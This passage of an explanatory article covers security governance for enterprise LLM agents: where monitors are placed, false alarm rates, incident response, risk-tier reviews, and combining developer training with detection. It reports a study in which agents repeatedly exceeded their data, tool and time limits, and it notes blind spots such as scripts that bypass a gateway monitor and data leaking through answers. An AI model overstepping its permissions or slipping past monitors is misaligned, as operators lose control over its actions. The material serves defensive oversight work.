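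Some problems appear only when an agent runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to test whether agents stayed within limits on matters such as data, tools and time. When an agent overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of that task's runs on average. If the same holds outside the tests, a team alerted to one violation should expect it to recur, so tightening the permission would be wiser than dismissing the alert.

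*guardscope* (2026) explains that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. For example, a monitor on the company's MCP gateway would miss a script that the agent runs on a laptop and that connects directly to the internet. Monitoring the operating system captures nearly every action but not its content, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs.

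False alarm rates vary widely between monitors. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. OpenAI reports far fewer alerts from the monitor on its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of monitored runs, and many of those came from deliberate tests. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

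AWS and the SANS Institute recommend collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts, according to Help Net Security. Detection software designed for human users may flag a coding agent's ordinary work as suspicious. But the collection starts with the riskiest agents, which are already running, so they need firm limits from the first day.

When an alert is real, responders need to both stop the agent and withdraw its credentials. OpenAI points out that another service may still hold a valid access token after the agent's task ends, while withdrawing a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The AWS and SANS guidance also recommends blocking outbound connections, disabling tools, restricting data and automatically suspending an agent when it crosses a threshold. Automatic suspension needs a precise trigger. If it relied on monitors like those with the 29.3% false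 alarm rate, it would interrupt nearly three in ten harmless runs.

### From an alert to a changed design

Microsoft illustrates its queries with an invented help desk agent. Someone on the support team builds it and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. The maker turns off the login because the agent is "only" for internal use. Microsoft's query for agents without a login finds it. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten risks, but doesn't say which ones.

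An alert that mentions only the missing login might not persuade the maker, who has already decided that a login is unnecessary. A better alert would mention both the missing login and the data it exposes: "Anyone with the link can question this agent, and it answers from the customer database." Microsoft mentions no tool for sending messages, but the agent can leak data without one, because its answers can give the data to a stranger. A developer who counts only email and web tools as external communication would miss this risk.

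The security team should suspend public access, then ask the maker what the agent is for. Microsoft recommends confirming the purpose and the owner before changing other settings. Suppose the maker explains that only support staff use the agent, to check orders and contact details. The repair could then go as follows:

1. Require a login and share the agent only with the support team.
2. Run the database tool with each user's own credentials, so that staff can't get records that they may not normally see.
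3. Limit the tool to reading order and contact data.
4. Try the old link without a login, then as an employee from another department, and confirm that both attempts fail.
5. Record that the agent needs a new review if it gains a way to send messages or starts to read text from customers.

Running the query again would confirm that the login is on, but not that the other changes worked. If the maker had said that customers need the agent, requiring an employee login would have defeated its purpose. The team could have built a public agent that reads only published help pages and a separate internal agent to handle the customer records. The original alert would have been the same in both cases, so somebody had to find out what the agent was for before choosing a fix.

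### Turning findings into lessons

Some published queries include a fix. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, an index of Microsoft's queries, shows that the query for plain-text passwords includes advice to move them to secure storage. When a query finds a dangerous combination of tools, the message should also name the tools, explain how they could lead to harm and offer at least one safer design that keeps the useful feature. OpenAI says operators should also know which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

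Somebody has to judge that evidence. Microsoft's IT department sorts agents into four groups by risk. It approves green agents automatically, publishes yellow ones while it reviews them, reviews amber ones before publication and requires a special exception for red ones. The assessment considers the agent's data, whether it can write as well as read, and how independently it acts. A developer who disagrees with an alert can therefore raise the disagreement in a review instead of turning the alert off. OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. Applying the same preference to exceptions would make the reviewer reconsider them after the agent changes.

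Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company combines such reviews with built-in limits and user education. Less technical staff get tools for building agents that can only retrieve information, and Microsoft doesn't review these agents in advance. Some of them can read both company documents and outside websites, so their safety depends on having no way to send data out. Google's guidance points out that an image in an answer can be enough to send data out. This example would be useful to teach even to people who build only simple agents.

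A company could turn its findings into lessons with little effort, though Microsoft doesn't describe a process for doing so. If several teams make the help desk agent's mistake, a trainer can remove the names from the inventory record and ask learners to judge the agent with and without the login. Learners would then see the tools and data they use at work.

Some repeated findings call for something other than training. Microsoft expects new agents to comply with its policies within 14 days, and says that agents tend to fall out of compliance when it introduces new policies or deadlines. Their owners may have followed the old rules and only need to be told about the new ones. If people keep making the same unsafe choice by accident, a safer default may prevent it more reliably than more training.

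The people who receive the findings also have to review them together. Garima Tiwari, who manages Microsoft's internal use of Agent 365, told Redmond Channel Partner that the hardest part was getting IT, security, product and business teams to look at the same information and make decisions together each week. She had expected the technology to be harder.

### Who does what

Education and detection are good at different parts of the work:

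| Task | What education contributes | What detection contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design before code exists | A developer can avoid a bad combination while the change is cheap | It has little to inspect |
| Weigh benefit against risk | People can ask what the agent is for and whether it needs each ability | It can list the abilities, but not judge whether they are worth the risk |
| Catch forgotten rules | It depends on memory and attention | It repeats the same check every time |
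| Notice changes after release | It helps the person who makes the change | It can also find changes by suppliers and colleagues, if the records are complete |
| Find unknown agents | It may persuade builders to register them | It can find them on the platforms it covers |
| Handle an unfamiliar danger | People can reason from the route that an attack would take | It may miss a danger that no rule or baseline covers |
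| Repair an agent | A developer can redesign it and keep its purpose | It can suggest standard repairs and confirm some of the changes |

### How each can weaken the other

A developer who expects a scan may stop thinking about the design and treat the absence of an alert as approval. But a clean result from Microsoft's queries means only that they found none of the ten problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns more generally that even the most sophisticated checker gives false assurance if its specification is wrong. If the specification allows an agent to send customer data to a supplier that doesn't need it, the checker will approve every transfer. Asking developers to judge a design before they see the scan result, as in the University of Washington class, gives them a reason to keep thinking about it.

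Too many false alarms can undo training. Developers who repeatedly investigate them learn that alerts are usually wrong, and may then ignore an alert about a design that is actually risky. A team could send developers only findings that show clearly how a design could cause harm and how to fix it, and have security staff check doubtful findings before passing them on.

Training can also weaken detection. People who have just finished a course may feel confident enough to dismiss a correct alert. They also know which features trigger a review, and may leave an agent off the register if reviews are slow or managers use the findings to assign blame. Faster reviews and blame-free reporting would make this less likely.

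### Measuring the value of the combination

Microsoft tracks how many agents comply with its policies and how long owners take to fix those that don't, but it publishes no results. Even good results wouldn't show how much training or detection had contributed. A company could find out by randomly assigning departments to get training, detection, both or neither.

Independent auditors should inspect a random sample of every department's agents, including unregistered ones, and estimate how long each dangerous combination lasted. The AWS and SANS guidance uses a similar measure, the time that a weakness stays open to attack. The number of problems found would be a poor measure, because departments with detection would find more. The auditors should also count useful agents that people wrongly blocked or abandoned.

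Suppose each group of departments would normally build 20 dangerous agents and leave them in use for 90 days. The lesson prevents ten of them. Detection finds 16 of the original 20 and gets each one fixed after ten days, but misses the other four:

| Group | Calculation | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 × 90 | 1,800 |
| Lesson only | 10 × 90 | 900 |
| Detection only | 16 × 10 + 4 × 90 | 520 |
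| Both, if the lesson prevents none of the four that detection misses | 6 × 10 + 4 × 90 | 420 |
| Both, if the lesson prevents all four | 10 × 10 | 100 |

The lesson prevents ten dangerous agents in both of the last two rows, but the exposure in one row is more than four times that in the other. The lesson adds most to detection if it prevents mistakes that the queries can't find, such as treating a database as trusted when strangers can write to it. A company that already has detection should therefore use the audits to see which mistakes its queries miss, and teach developers about those first.
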